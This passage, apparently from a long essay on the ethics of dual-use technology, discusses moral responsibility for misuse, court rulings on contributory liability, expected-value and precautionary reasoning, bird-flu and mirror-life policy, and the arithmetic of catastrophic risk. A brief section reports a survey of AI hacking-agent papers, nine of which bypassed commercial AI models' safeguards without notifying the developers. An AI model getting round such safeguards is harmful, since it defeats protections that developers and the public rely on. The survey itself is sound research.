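Forge, in another chapter, rejects the defence more firmly. He considers a scientist who works on reprocessing nuclear fuel to dispose of hazardous waste, knowing that others could use her work to make material for bombs. He thinks she is responsible for what she intends, what she foresees, and even what she should have foreseen. He compares scientists to a railway guard who forgets to check that a carriage door is closed. The guard neither wanted nor expected anyone to fall out, but checking the door was his job. Forge thinks looking ahead is part of a scientist's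 job because science affects people so deeply.

This seems right as an account of what scientists have to think about, but Forge's rule for justifying risky research is less convincing. He believes that morality forbids us to harm people but only encourages us to prevent harm, and he concludes that a good use can help justify risky research only if it prevents harm. By that rule, a compiler's developers could cite software that catches dangerous prescriptions as justification, but not software that runs payrolls, games and online shops. The rule would exclude most of what people value in a general-purpose technology.

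### "Someone else chose to do it"

The driver hits the pedestrian directly, whereas a compiler harms a hospital only if a criminal decides to use it in an attack. Philosophers call the criminal's role intervening agency. This is one reason Uniacke thinks dual-use dilemmas are not typical cases of double effect. Another is that the driver can be almost certain what will happen, while a toolmaker often can't estimate how likely the harm is.

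Uniacke compares two cases to see how much another person's choice matters. In one, the Gestapo threatens to kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. If that person stays silent and the Gestapo kills the hostage, the killing is wholly the Gestapo's doing, because the silence did not give them the means. In the other, a bartender takes a job knowing that, however careful they are, they will almost certainly serve someone who then drives home drunk. If that driver kills someone, it was the driver who chose to drive, but the bartender supplied the alcohol.

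Uniacke suggests that we are accountable for another person's wrongdoing if we can reasonably foresee it and our action gives that person the means or the opportunity. Toolmakers therefore resemble bartenders. Working in a bar isn't wrong, but a bartender has a stronger duty than other people to stop a drunk customer from driving, because serving the drinks helped to create the danger.

The philosopher Seumas Miller, writing in the same volume, proposes a "no means to harm" principle, under which we should not foreseeably provide the means of doing great, deliberate harm to people who would do it given the chance. Miller allows exceptions, such as supplying guns to the police. The principle applies well to a scientist who publishes a way to make a virus deadlier, but less well to someone who releases a compiler, because very few of the people who download one want to do great harm.

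Miller accepts that a maker's responsibility may shrink when somebody else directly causes the harm, but adds that a maker with less responsibility still has some. The defence is therefore a good reason to blame de Guzman far more than Microsoft, but a much weaker reason to conclude that Microsoft had no reason to think about people like him.

### "It isn't my business how people use it"

Some scientists have claimed that they don't need to think about misuse, a view Thomas Douglas calls scientific isolationism in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb and said that when you see something "technically sweet", you do it first and argue about what to do with it later. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, reacting to a story about cruise missiles in the science section of *Time*,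 said that the use and misuse of knowledge belonged to politicians, engineers and technologists.

Douglas compares scientists to people who sell dangerous goods. We expect an arms manufacturer to consider what customers might do with its weapons, and we expect the same of a company that sells household cleaning chemicals people can use to make illegal drugs. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so Douglas thinks isolationists need to explain why scientists should be held to a different standard.

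The comparison is imperfect because a chemical company can refuse a suspicious order, while a scientist who has published a result, or a programmer who has released a free compiler, can no longer choose who uses it. But this difference makes isolationism look worse. If publication is the last point at which scientists have any control, they have more reason than a shopkeeper to think about misuse before they publish.

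One reply is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Douglas answers that this could excuse scientists from considering misuse only if knowledge mattered more than nearly everything else. A government that believed this would fund hospitals and schools only so far as they helped science. Another reply is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. But when a government lets manufacturers sell weapons to rebels in a civil war, it is also very hard to predict where the weapons will end up, and few people would excuse the government from trying to predict it.

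The best argument for isolationism is based on a division of moral labour. A defence lawyer fights for the client and relies on the court to reach a just verdict. Similarly, scientists could concentrate on finding things out while official bodies, with experts in security and ethics, decided which research was too dangerous. This would avoid duplicated effort and give each task to the people best at it.

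Douglas replies that scientists can rely on such bodies only if they exist and do the work. When he wrote in 2014, ethics committees generally looked at how researchers treated human subjects, not at how others might use the findings, and most funders did not consider misuse either. He also argues that even a well-run system would be safer if scientists made a quick check of their own in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe.

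He would let scientists ignore misuse in most other cases, provided that the official bodies fulfil their responsibilities. This limit is sensible, since a programmer who speeds up one part of a compiler does not need to consider criminal uses first. But it does not help anyone facing a real dual-use problem, because the risk of misuse is already serious in those cases.

### Sharing responsibility

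A general tool rarely has a single maker. Thousands of people may have worked on a free compiler, using ideas that go back to the 1950s, and each can point out that their part was tiny.

Miller argues that people who act together can be responsible together. If five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, even if no single wound was enough to kill him. But Miller thinks that people who make very small contributions to a huge project over many years, as scientists did in mapping the human genome, may each have only a minimal share of responsibility for the outcome.

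Miller also says that shared responsibility can disappear when a harm is unlikely, far in the future and dependent on the choices of many other people. That excuses John Backus's team at IBM, who described Fortran 43 years before the ILOVEYOU worm. It doesn't fully excuse people who work on compilers today, since they can be nearly sure that somebody will write malware with the next version. For them, another of his distinctions is more useful. A group that isn't responsible for a harm may still be responsible for failing to take adequate precautions against it.

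Douglas adds that people may have reason not to join a group that does wrong, even if their own contribution makes no real difference. He compares this to reducing one's carbon emissions. The argument works only if the group is doing wrong. Working on a compiler doesn't make someone part of a collective wrong unless it is wrong to release compilers, and we have seen no good reason to think it is.

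Shared responsibility is easy to evade because everyone can wait for someone else to act. The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones, writing for Impact Ethics, suggests asking who could notice a risk and whether they are able and willing to do something about it. A researcher can change an experiment, a funder can attach conditions to a grant, and a government can regulate particular uses. Asking these questions is more helpful than dividing up the blame because it shows each of them what to do next.

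### What is left when millions of people use the tool?

If the developers of a popular compiler know only that some of its users are criminals, they must consider whether it does more good than harm, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them blameworthy for a particular attack they couldn't have foreseen.

The developers' remaining duties are modest. They should not advertise to criminals or add features that are useful mainly to them. They should take precautions that barely inconvenience honest users. They should also respond to any particular misuse they learn about. For example, if someone asks on the project's forum for help hiding malware from a hospital, the developers should refuse, because they now know what this person intends to do.

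These duties grow with the maker's knowledge and control. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers may be able to see that a customer is planning an attack, and it can close the account. If it notices and keeps serving the customer, it shares responsibility for any resulting harm, much as a bartender does after pouring another drink for someone who is about to drive.

### Where American courts draw the line

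Judges have decided similar questions about video recorders, social media and guns. They ruled on whether a company must pay for someone else's wrongdoing, which is a narrower question than whether it behaved well. But their rulings are useful because they had to decide when a company is liable and when it isn't.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film companies sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which let people copy television programmes. A lower court had found that illegal copying was the machine's main or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court still ruled for Sony, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. This test is generous to makers. A product can pass it even if many people use it illegally, and a compiler passes it very easily.

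A company that encourages unlawful uses of its product can be liable even if the product also has lawful ones. *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies that distributed file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, as the Betamax did, but the companies promoted it as a way to copy music and films illegally and advertised to people who had used similar earlier services. They also earned more as more people used it. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find them liable.

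The harder cases are about companies that know of misuse and don't do enough to stop it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had helped the Islamic State by hosting its propaganda. The Court disagreed, reasoning that the companies had offered their platforms to everyone and, at worst, had "stood back and watched" while terrorists used them.

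Mexico made a similar claim against seven American gun manufacturers, saying that they kept supplying guns although they knew some dealers sold them illegally to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). An American law gives gun makers special protection from such suits, but the Court relied mainly on ordinary rules about helping a crime. Under those rules, a merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not to dealers, and Mexico had not named the dealers who were breaking the law.

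The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied a small-town doctor with 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this one was getting at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy offered him special discounts, pressed him to buy more and carried on after the authorities had warned it. It knew about this particular customer and actively helped him.

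### A billion-dollar case about knowledge

In 2026 the Court considered the case of Cox Communications, which provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but according to Sony it cut off only 32 subscribers for copyright infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

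The US Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intends people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowledge alone is not enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions that had treated knowledge as sufficient.

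Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. Under it, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who explains that the other company in town cut him off after years of piracy. Sotomayor would have kept the ordinary law on aiding and abetting, under which someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person can be liable, even without wanting it to happen. Cox didn't have such knowledge, because each notice identified a connection and not the person using it.

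Sotomayor's version is a better guide to ethics because it distinguishes a provider who knows nothing about a customer from one who has just heard the customer confess, as Uniacke's account of the bartender does. The majority's rule has the practical advantage that companies can tell in advance whether they are breaking the law.

### Tools made for breaking in

Germany made a similar distinction for software in 2007, when it criminalized producing or distributing programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept other people's data. Security testers feared that the law covered their everyday tools, and several people, including the head of a security company and a university lecturer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

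In May 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because it thought the complainants ran no real risk of prosecution. It explained that the law applies only if someone developed or altered a program intending to commit such crimes, and only if there are outward signs of that intention, for example in the program's design or in advertising that clearly aims at illegal use. A program is not covered merely because it is suitable for crime. The established testing tools Nessus and Metasploit are suitable for crime, but companies use them every day to check their own systems.

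The American and German judges applied different laws but looked for much the same things. Distributing a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself create liability, but doing so for the purpose of helping lawbreakers can, and active encouragement is strong evidence of that purpose. General knowledge that some customers will misuse a product is not enough. Specific knowledge matters more, at least outside American copyright law, especially when the seller gives a customer special help. Microsoft would not be liable for ILOVEYOU under these tests, because it supplied a scripting language for routine tasks and knew nothing of de Guzman's plans.

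A drawback of these tests is that a company may prefer not to learn about specific misuse, since that knowledge can make it liable. The gun manufacturers benefited because Mexico could not show that they knew which dealers were breaking the law. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the decision correct. A critical comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), argues that companies have little incentive to reduce harm from profitable activities, and that lawsuits can change this by making them pay for it.

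Both could be right, because it would be unfair to call a manufacturer an accomplice to dealers it can't identify, but the manufacturer may still be at fault for never trying to identify them. Forge's view that people can be responsible for what they should have foreseen covers this case, while the law on accomplices mostly does not. The official summary of the gun decision says that responsible manufacturers might well put limits on their distributors, but it doesn't treat a failure to do so as helping a crime.

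### Do makers take precautions voluntarily?

If the law leaves most precautions to a maker's conscience, it matters how many makers take them. Some evidence comes from research on AI agents that break into computer systems. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented such agents.

Of these papers, 57% recognised that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or explaining how to defend against AI attackers specifically. Including general security advice raises the figure to 33%. Happe and Cito write that the safeguards commonly protect "the experiment, not the public", and 91% of the papers described how the researchers had kept the agent from causing damage during their own experiments.

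The researchers had released their source code for 39% of the papers. Nine papers described bypassing the safeguards of a commercial or public AI model, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Only four papers weighed the harms against the benefits and explicitly stated a decision about whether to go ahead.

The survey may make researchers look more careless than they were, because it covers only what they wrote down. Another 43% of the papers did not mention whether the code was available, and some of those researchers may have withheld it for safety. Most of the agents also used well-known attacks, so general advice might be enough to defend against them. Even so, nearly half of the papers that recognised the danger offered no countermeasure. These were tools for breaking into computers, so their makers almost certainly foresaw misuse.

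Six leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet their ethics rules. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to list what they have done to reduce harms or state which harms remain. Happe and Cito doubt that this will be enough, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms. They would prefer that conferences ask what concrete steps authors took to prevent misuse and how much harm those authors are prepared to accept.

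## When does the risk of misuse justify holding a technology back?

Happe and Cito would like researchers to state how much harm they are prepared to accept. To do that, researchers first need a way to weigh the harm against the good their work might do. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas proposes a method based on simple arithmetic.

He first gives a full definition of the dual-use problem, which arises when someone has to choose between options that affect whether a scientific output, such as a finding or a device, comes into existence or spreads. People could use that output well or badly, and any option that makes the good use more likely also makes the bad use more likely. Given this trade-off, and anything else that matters morally, it is unclear which option is right.

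The definition covers officials and journal editors as well as scientists, and it allows for compromises such as publishing only part of a paper. It leaves out easy cases, where a toolmaker can block a misuse without losing any good use. The toolmaker should do so, because there is no trade-off.

### A vaccine and an attack

Douglas illustrates the method with a simplified version of a real dispute about bird flu. A scientist is deciding whether to study how a flu virus could start spreading through the air between people. If the project goes ahead, it has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of helping terrorists kill 100,000 people. Douglas assumes that nobody else would make the discovery and that nothing else matters morally.

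| Outcome | Probability | Net lives saved | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **−2,500** |

The total in the last column is the project's expected value, the average result with each outcome weighted by its probability. Here it is a net loss of 2,500 lives. Abandoning the project would certainly result in no net gain or loss of lives, so by this method the scientist should abandon it, even though there is a 95% chance that no attack would happen.

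The project's expected benefit is 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500 lives saved, and its expected harm is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 lives lost. The two would be equal if the probability of an attack were 2,500 / 100,000, or 2.5%. The project is worth doing only if the probability is lower than that.

At a 1% chance of an attack, the project would save 1,500 lives on average. The right decision therefore changes somewhere between 1% and 5%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a bioterrorist attack that precisely. The break-even figure is still useful because both sides can see what they have to argue about. Supporters need to show that the risk is below 2.5%, or that the vaccine would save many more than 5,000 people.

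The example also treats the vaccine and the attack as unrelated, but a vaccine that was ready before the attack would probably save many of the victims. If it halved the deaths, the expected loss would fall from 2,500 lives to 1,250. Whether the protection or the weapon comes first can therefore matter a great deal.

### If someone else would do it anyway

Scientists usually have rivals who might complete a project they abandon. Douglas points out that abandoning it therefore still carries a chance of benefit or harm, which a scientist should compare with the possible benefits and harms of continuing.

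Suppose there is an 80% chance that another team would make the same discovery, with the same consequences. Going ahead still has an expected value of −2,500 lives, while holding back has an expected value of 0.8 × −2,500, or −2,000. Holding back therefore saves an expected 500 lives, a fifth as many as if no other team would make the discovery, but it is still the better choice. The break-even probability remains 2.5%.

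"Someone else will do it" is not by itself a reason to go ahead with harmful work. Beneficial work also matters less if someone else would do it anyway. If the chance of an attack were 1%, the project would be worth 1,500 lives, but doing it would save only 300 more than leaving it to the other team.

Replaceability can reverse the decision if the rivals are more dangerous. Suppose the other team would publish carelessly, raising the chance of an attack to 7%. Its project would have an expected value of −4,500, so an 80% chance of the project going ahead has an expected value of −3,600. The careful team would then do less harm by going first. But nearly every team thinks it is the careful one, and the argument holds only if going first stops the others from publishing carelessly.

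These figures also leave out the value of delay. If a rival would need three more years to develop the technology, holding it back gives vaccine developers and the police three years to prepare.

### Uses that nobody can list

Douglas accepts that real cases have far more possible outcomes than his example. An attack can be mild or severe, and people can use the same knowledge many times. He thinks this makes the calculation much more complicated but not impossible in principle. He leaves open whether it should include every possible outcome, only the most likely ones, or all those that someone could reasonably foresee.

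A list of foreseeable outcomes may cover most of what matters about a single flu experiment but leave out nearly everything that matters about a general tool. In 1957 the designers of Fortran could have listed scientific calculations as a use, but they could hardly have foreseen online shops or email worms. The missing uses include good and bad ones, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

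One way to avoid this problem is to skip the list and look at what similar tools have done. This works well for a new version of a compiler, because people have improved compilers for almost seventy years and the benefits have plainly been far greater than the harm. It works badly for the hardest decisions, which are about tools unlike any before them.

### Six criticisms of the method

Douglas considers six criticisms. He doesn't say whether they are right, but asks how much of the method would survive if they were.

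One problem with calculating expected value is that no single scale measures everything that matters. Counting lives ignores illness, for example, and measuring healthy years of life ignores the privacy people lose to security measures after an attack. Another problem is that the probabilities and values are often guesses. In response to both problems, Douglas suggests calculating with the best measure and estimates available and treating the result as an imperfect guide. A scientist could still reject the option with the higher expected value because its risks are much less certain.

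The third criticism is that people's estimates are biased. They exaggerate dangers they can easily picture and give too little weight to the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. Douglas replies that a bias may be easier to notice in written numbers than in an expert's intuition. If people consistently underestimate disasters, they could also correct for this by giving the worst outcomes extra weight. That would increase the error if they were exaggerating instead, so it requires good evidence about which way the bias goes.

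The fourth is that careful calculation takes time and money. Douglas suggests that scientists follow simple rules, such as ignoring misuse unless there is a clear risk of it, and leave the hard cases to expert committees.

Even if these four criticisms are correct and people do better by not calculating expected value, the right choice can still be the one with the highest expected value. The last two criticisms are about that standard itself.

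It may be rational to avoid risk. Suppose that publishing a finding has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Publishing and staying silent then both have an expected value of zero, yet many people would think it better to stay silent. It may also matter how someone contributes to a harm. A scientist might give less weight to a harm that a terrorist chooses to inflict, according to the views about intention and other people's choices that Uniacke and Miller discuss.

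Douglas thinks expected value can still be the starting point, and that anyone who wants to add another factor should have to justify it. They could add it by adjusting the weights, which would at least require them to state how much they think intentions or risks matter. He admits that the result is not much like the original method. It can identify clear mistakes, such as taking a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100,000 lives to save a few thousand, but it can't settle close cases.

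### Precaution

People who distrust such estimates often prefer precaution. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason for governments to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

This version is modest and hard to dispute. It rebuts the argument that officials should do nothing about a dangerous experiment until someone proves that terrorists are interested. But it doesn't establish how much they should give up, since a measure counts as cost-effective only if its benefits justify what is given up.

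A stronger version of the precautionary principle would hold back anything that might cause serious harm until its makers show that it is safe. But holding back can cause serious harm too. A flu experiment might lead to an attack, and cancelling it might leave people without a vaccine in a natural pandemic, so the strong principle would forbid both running the experiment and cancelling it. It would also forbid every new general tool, because nobody can show that a tool is safe in all the uses people will find for it. Precaution is more persuasive when one misuse could be catastrophic and the benefits lost are small.

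### Limits taken from free speech

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, think it can be right for governments to censor the most dangerous research, but they don't trust officials to decide what to censor by weighing costs and benefits alone. Authoritarian governments routinely defend censorship by pointing to the dangers of what they suppress. Even honest regulators have a reason to be too strict, because the public will blame them for an attack they failed to prevent but won't thank them for a cure they allowed. If scientists can't predict what a regulator will object to, they will avoid harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

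Evans and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from the law and philosophy of free speech, such as keeping the people who judge research separate from those with an interest in the result. The US National Institutes of Health funds experiments that make viruses more dangerous and also chooses the members of the board that advises the government on such work. In 2014 it dismissed the board's original members just as concern about the experiments was growing.

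Another safeguard is the test American courts apply when a government restricts speech because of its content. The restriction must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to it, and be the least restrictive measure available. Evans and colleagues would apply a similar test to censorship of research, and a less demanding one to milder measures such as withdrawing funds.

An argument by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon can help decide which dangers justify a restriction. Both bomb-making instructions and arguments for revolution can lead to violence, but Scanlon thinks a government may ban only the instructions, because people can accept that ban and still decide for themselves what to believe. By the same reasoning, a government could restrict a method for starting a pandemic, which all reasonable people regard as a danger, but not climate data that officials find inconvenient.

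Delay can sometimes meet these conditions. After finding a new form of botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin, researchers agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. They published the sequence in June 2015, once they knew an existing antitoxin worked against the toxin. Defenders lost little from the delay, and attackers did not have the sequence in the meantime.

A government that banned compilers to stop malware would fail the test because nearly everyone affected would be innocent. But the test applies only to government restrictions on other people's work. A company that decides not to release its own program isn't censoring anybody, so it needs another way to decide whether the benefits of withholding the program outweigh the harms.

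### Speeding up protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that bans could be fully effective and proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 he called this differential technological development (his definition is discussed in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). The aim is to slow the introduction of dangerous technologies and speed up that of useful ones, especially those that protect people from the hazards of other inventions. In biology, for example, Bostrom wanted to increase research on vaccines and sensors and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, also emphasises timing, and cites low-emission energy as a case where governments have pushed a safer technology ahead of a riskier one.

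This fits the point that a vaccine saves more people if it exists before an attack. It also requires less restraint, because a short delay may be enough. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

Nielsen's main objection is that people can't agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. A vaccine can help an attacker who gives it to one side and withholds it from the other. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen accepts that many existing cases, such as flame-retardant building materials, are clear, but the policy is supposed to guide investment in technologies whose effects nobody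 has yet seen.

The objection is most serious for general tools. Attackers and defenders both use compilers to build their software, so a compiler can't be classed as either offensive or defensive. Bostrom treated advances that help both sides equally as neutral for security, though often valuable for other reasons. On that view, there is no case for holding compilers back. The policy can still guide choices about particular features, such as by favouring work on memory-safe languages like Rust.

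### Bird flu, 2011 to 2026

The dispute behind Douglas's example began in 2011, when two teams separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu behaves in people. The ordinary virus rarely infects humans, but 52% of the 854 people with recorded infections by 2016 had died. Evans and colleagues report that a pandemic with a similar death rate could kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people, although they note that the altered viruses were less deadly, at least to ferrets.

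The government's advisory board asked for key details of the methods to be left out of the two papers, which *Science* and *Nature* were considering. It withdrew its objection in 2012, after the teams had revised the papers and explained the public health benefits more fully. The board had no power to stop publication. In 2005, when it approved a paper on rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, the editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

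Flu researchers also stopped this work voluntarily and resumed it in January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The pause shows that scientists can act together when a field is small. But they had agreed only to a temporary pause, and many still thought the experiments were worth doing.

The government then changed its rules repeatedly. Under a 2012 policy, agencies could ask scientists to remove details voluntarily or, in some cases, could classify the work. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful, and in 2017 it issued new guidance on reviewing such proposals. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that a 2024 policy extended special review to more studies, though fewer than the government had first proposed.

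In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced all of these policies with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments likely to have any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily, making it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. Work that might have such a result needs approval from an independent review body. A scientist who fails to report a dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

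Under the ban, an experiment counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", which a footnote tells officials to weigh against any contribution to medical protection. Scientists therefore have to predict how officials will judge that balance. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials' application of the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) says the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

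Some evidence suggests that the controls catch the wrong projects. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that about half of the 40 projects halted in 2025 under an earlier presidential order concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that paused work would remain paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Evans and colleagues predicted this over-regulation, but the independent review body is close to what they recommended.

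### Mirror bacteria

Scientists reached much wider agreement about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that it could spread unchecked, driving many species extinct.

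Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but some researchers were working on its basic elements out of curiosity. In 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) explained the danger in *Science*. Nielsen recounts that many of the researchers then publicly gave up the work.

Their view has gained support since then. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the judgement in its title. Some scientists are now pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But 虎嗅网 reported in September that no government had passed a law against the research, and that scientists disagreed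 about a ban.

This work was easier to give up for several reasons. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life may become possible in 10 to 30 years, so no company or patient depends on it yet. Some of the hoped-for medical benefits would come from mirror-image molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. A mirror bacterium would also threaten the people who made it, so even a hostile government has little reason to want one.

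In Douglas's terms, the harm could be enormous and the benefits lost are small, so restraint is justified even if the probability is very low. There were also few others who could have done the work instead, because few people had the necessary skills and many of them took part in the decision. But the agreement hasn't faced a hard test, since it is fairly easy to give up something that nobody can do yet. As the tools improve, it will become harder to keep others from trying. Useful research on mirror molecules may also make the organism easier to create, so scientists still have to decide where to stop.

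### Could makers of general tools do the same?

Bird flu research was harder to restrain because scientists disagreed about its benefits. But governments had some influence, since the work needed specialised laboratories and often public money. The 2026 policy does not ban privately funded experiments, though universities that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous work they do with other funds.

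A compiler has almost none of the features that helped in these two cases. It already exists, its benefits are enormous, and nobody can get them in another way. If one team stopped, thousands of people in many countries could continue the work without a rare laboratory or a government grant. Most of them would rightly think stopping was a mistake.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen replies that public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Nuclear power is a fair exception, since each plant needs a site, a licence and billions of dollars, which gives opponents many chances to intervene. General tools usually don't have these requirements, though training a leading AI model also takes a great deal of money and equipment.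 This is one reason Anthropic could limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, at least for a time.

The 2026 policy largely exempts purely computational research, including software that can design new biological agents. Its restrictions apply once a scientist proposes to make one of those agents in a laboratory. Biologists therefore keep a tool with many good uses, and officials concentrate on the few dangerous projects. This division is sensible as long as making the agent remains difficult. Malware has no laboratory stage at which officials could step in, because a finished program is ready to use.

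## Does the answer change if one misuse could be catastrophic?

Hardly anyone who can work with dangerous viruses wants to start a pandemic. That is reassuring while a few hundred people have the skill, but less so if better tools give it to a million. When one misuse could kill a large part of humanity, the harm one person does can outweigh all the good the others do.

### How rare actors add up

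Suppose that *N* people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any given year. The chance that a particular person doesn't is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, the results are:

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a year |
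|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

When few people are involved, ten times as many people means about ten times the risk. A million people would cause one catastrophe a year on average, but the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%, not 100%, because some years would have several and others none.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long a civilisation might last. The median survival time is about 0.7 / (*N* × *p*) years. Sotos estimated how many people could exploit some future genetic technique for ending civilisation by counting the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which came to about 180,000. With *p* at one in a million, the median survival time would be 3.8 years.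 *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) also considers an attack so expensive that only 2,755 people or organisations could carry it out. With the same *p*, the median would be 251 years.

These figures aren't forecasts, because as far as anyone knows no such technique exists, and one in a million is a guess. The 180,000 scientists must also include many who could not make and spread a weapon alone, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure with germs suggests.

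The true value of *p* may be much lower, as it seems to be for drivers who could plough into a crowd. If there were ten such attacks a year among a billion drivers, *p* would be one in a hundred million. But even at that rate, if a million people were able to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 1% a year, or 63% over a century.

### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

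The formula assumes that people act independently, but members of a cult act together. If the million people belonged to a thousand groups, and each group had a one-in-a-million chance of acting, the yearly risk would be 0.1%. On the other hand, one attack might inspire others, which matters if it takes several attacks to devastate a civilisation.

The formula also uses the same *p* for everyone. If one person in the million were certain to act and the others never would, the average would still be one in a million, but a catastrophe would be certain. Sotos concludes that a spread of probabilities around the average makes the true risk higher than his results. That is correct if people differ and we know the average. If we are unsure of the average itself, that uncertainty lowers the risk. For example, if *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million for everyone, the yearly risk from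 a million people is 43%, not 63%.

*N* and *p* may change over time. Sotos calculates that a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows by 1% a year. Better defences lengthen survival time by reducing that number. A long period without a catastrophe is also some evidence that *p* is low, at least for the people who could have caused one during that time.

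Accidents can make *p* much larger than malice alone would. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of people who each have a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake. With about 460 such people, disaster would be 99% likely within ten years. Restricting access would reduce accidents as well as misuse.

### The urn of inventions

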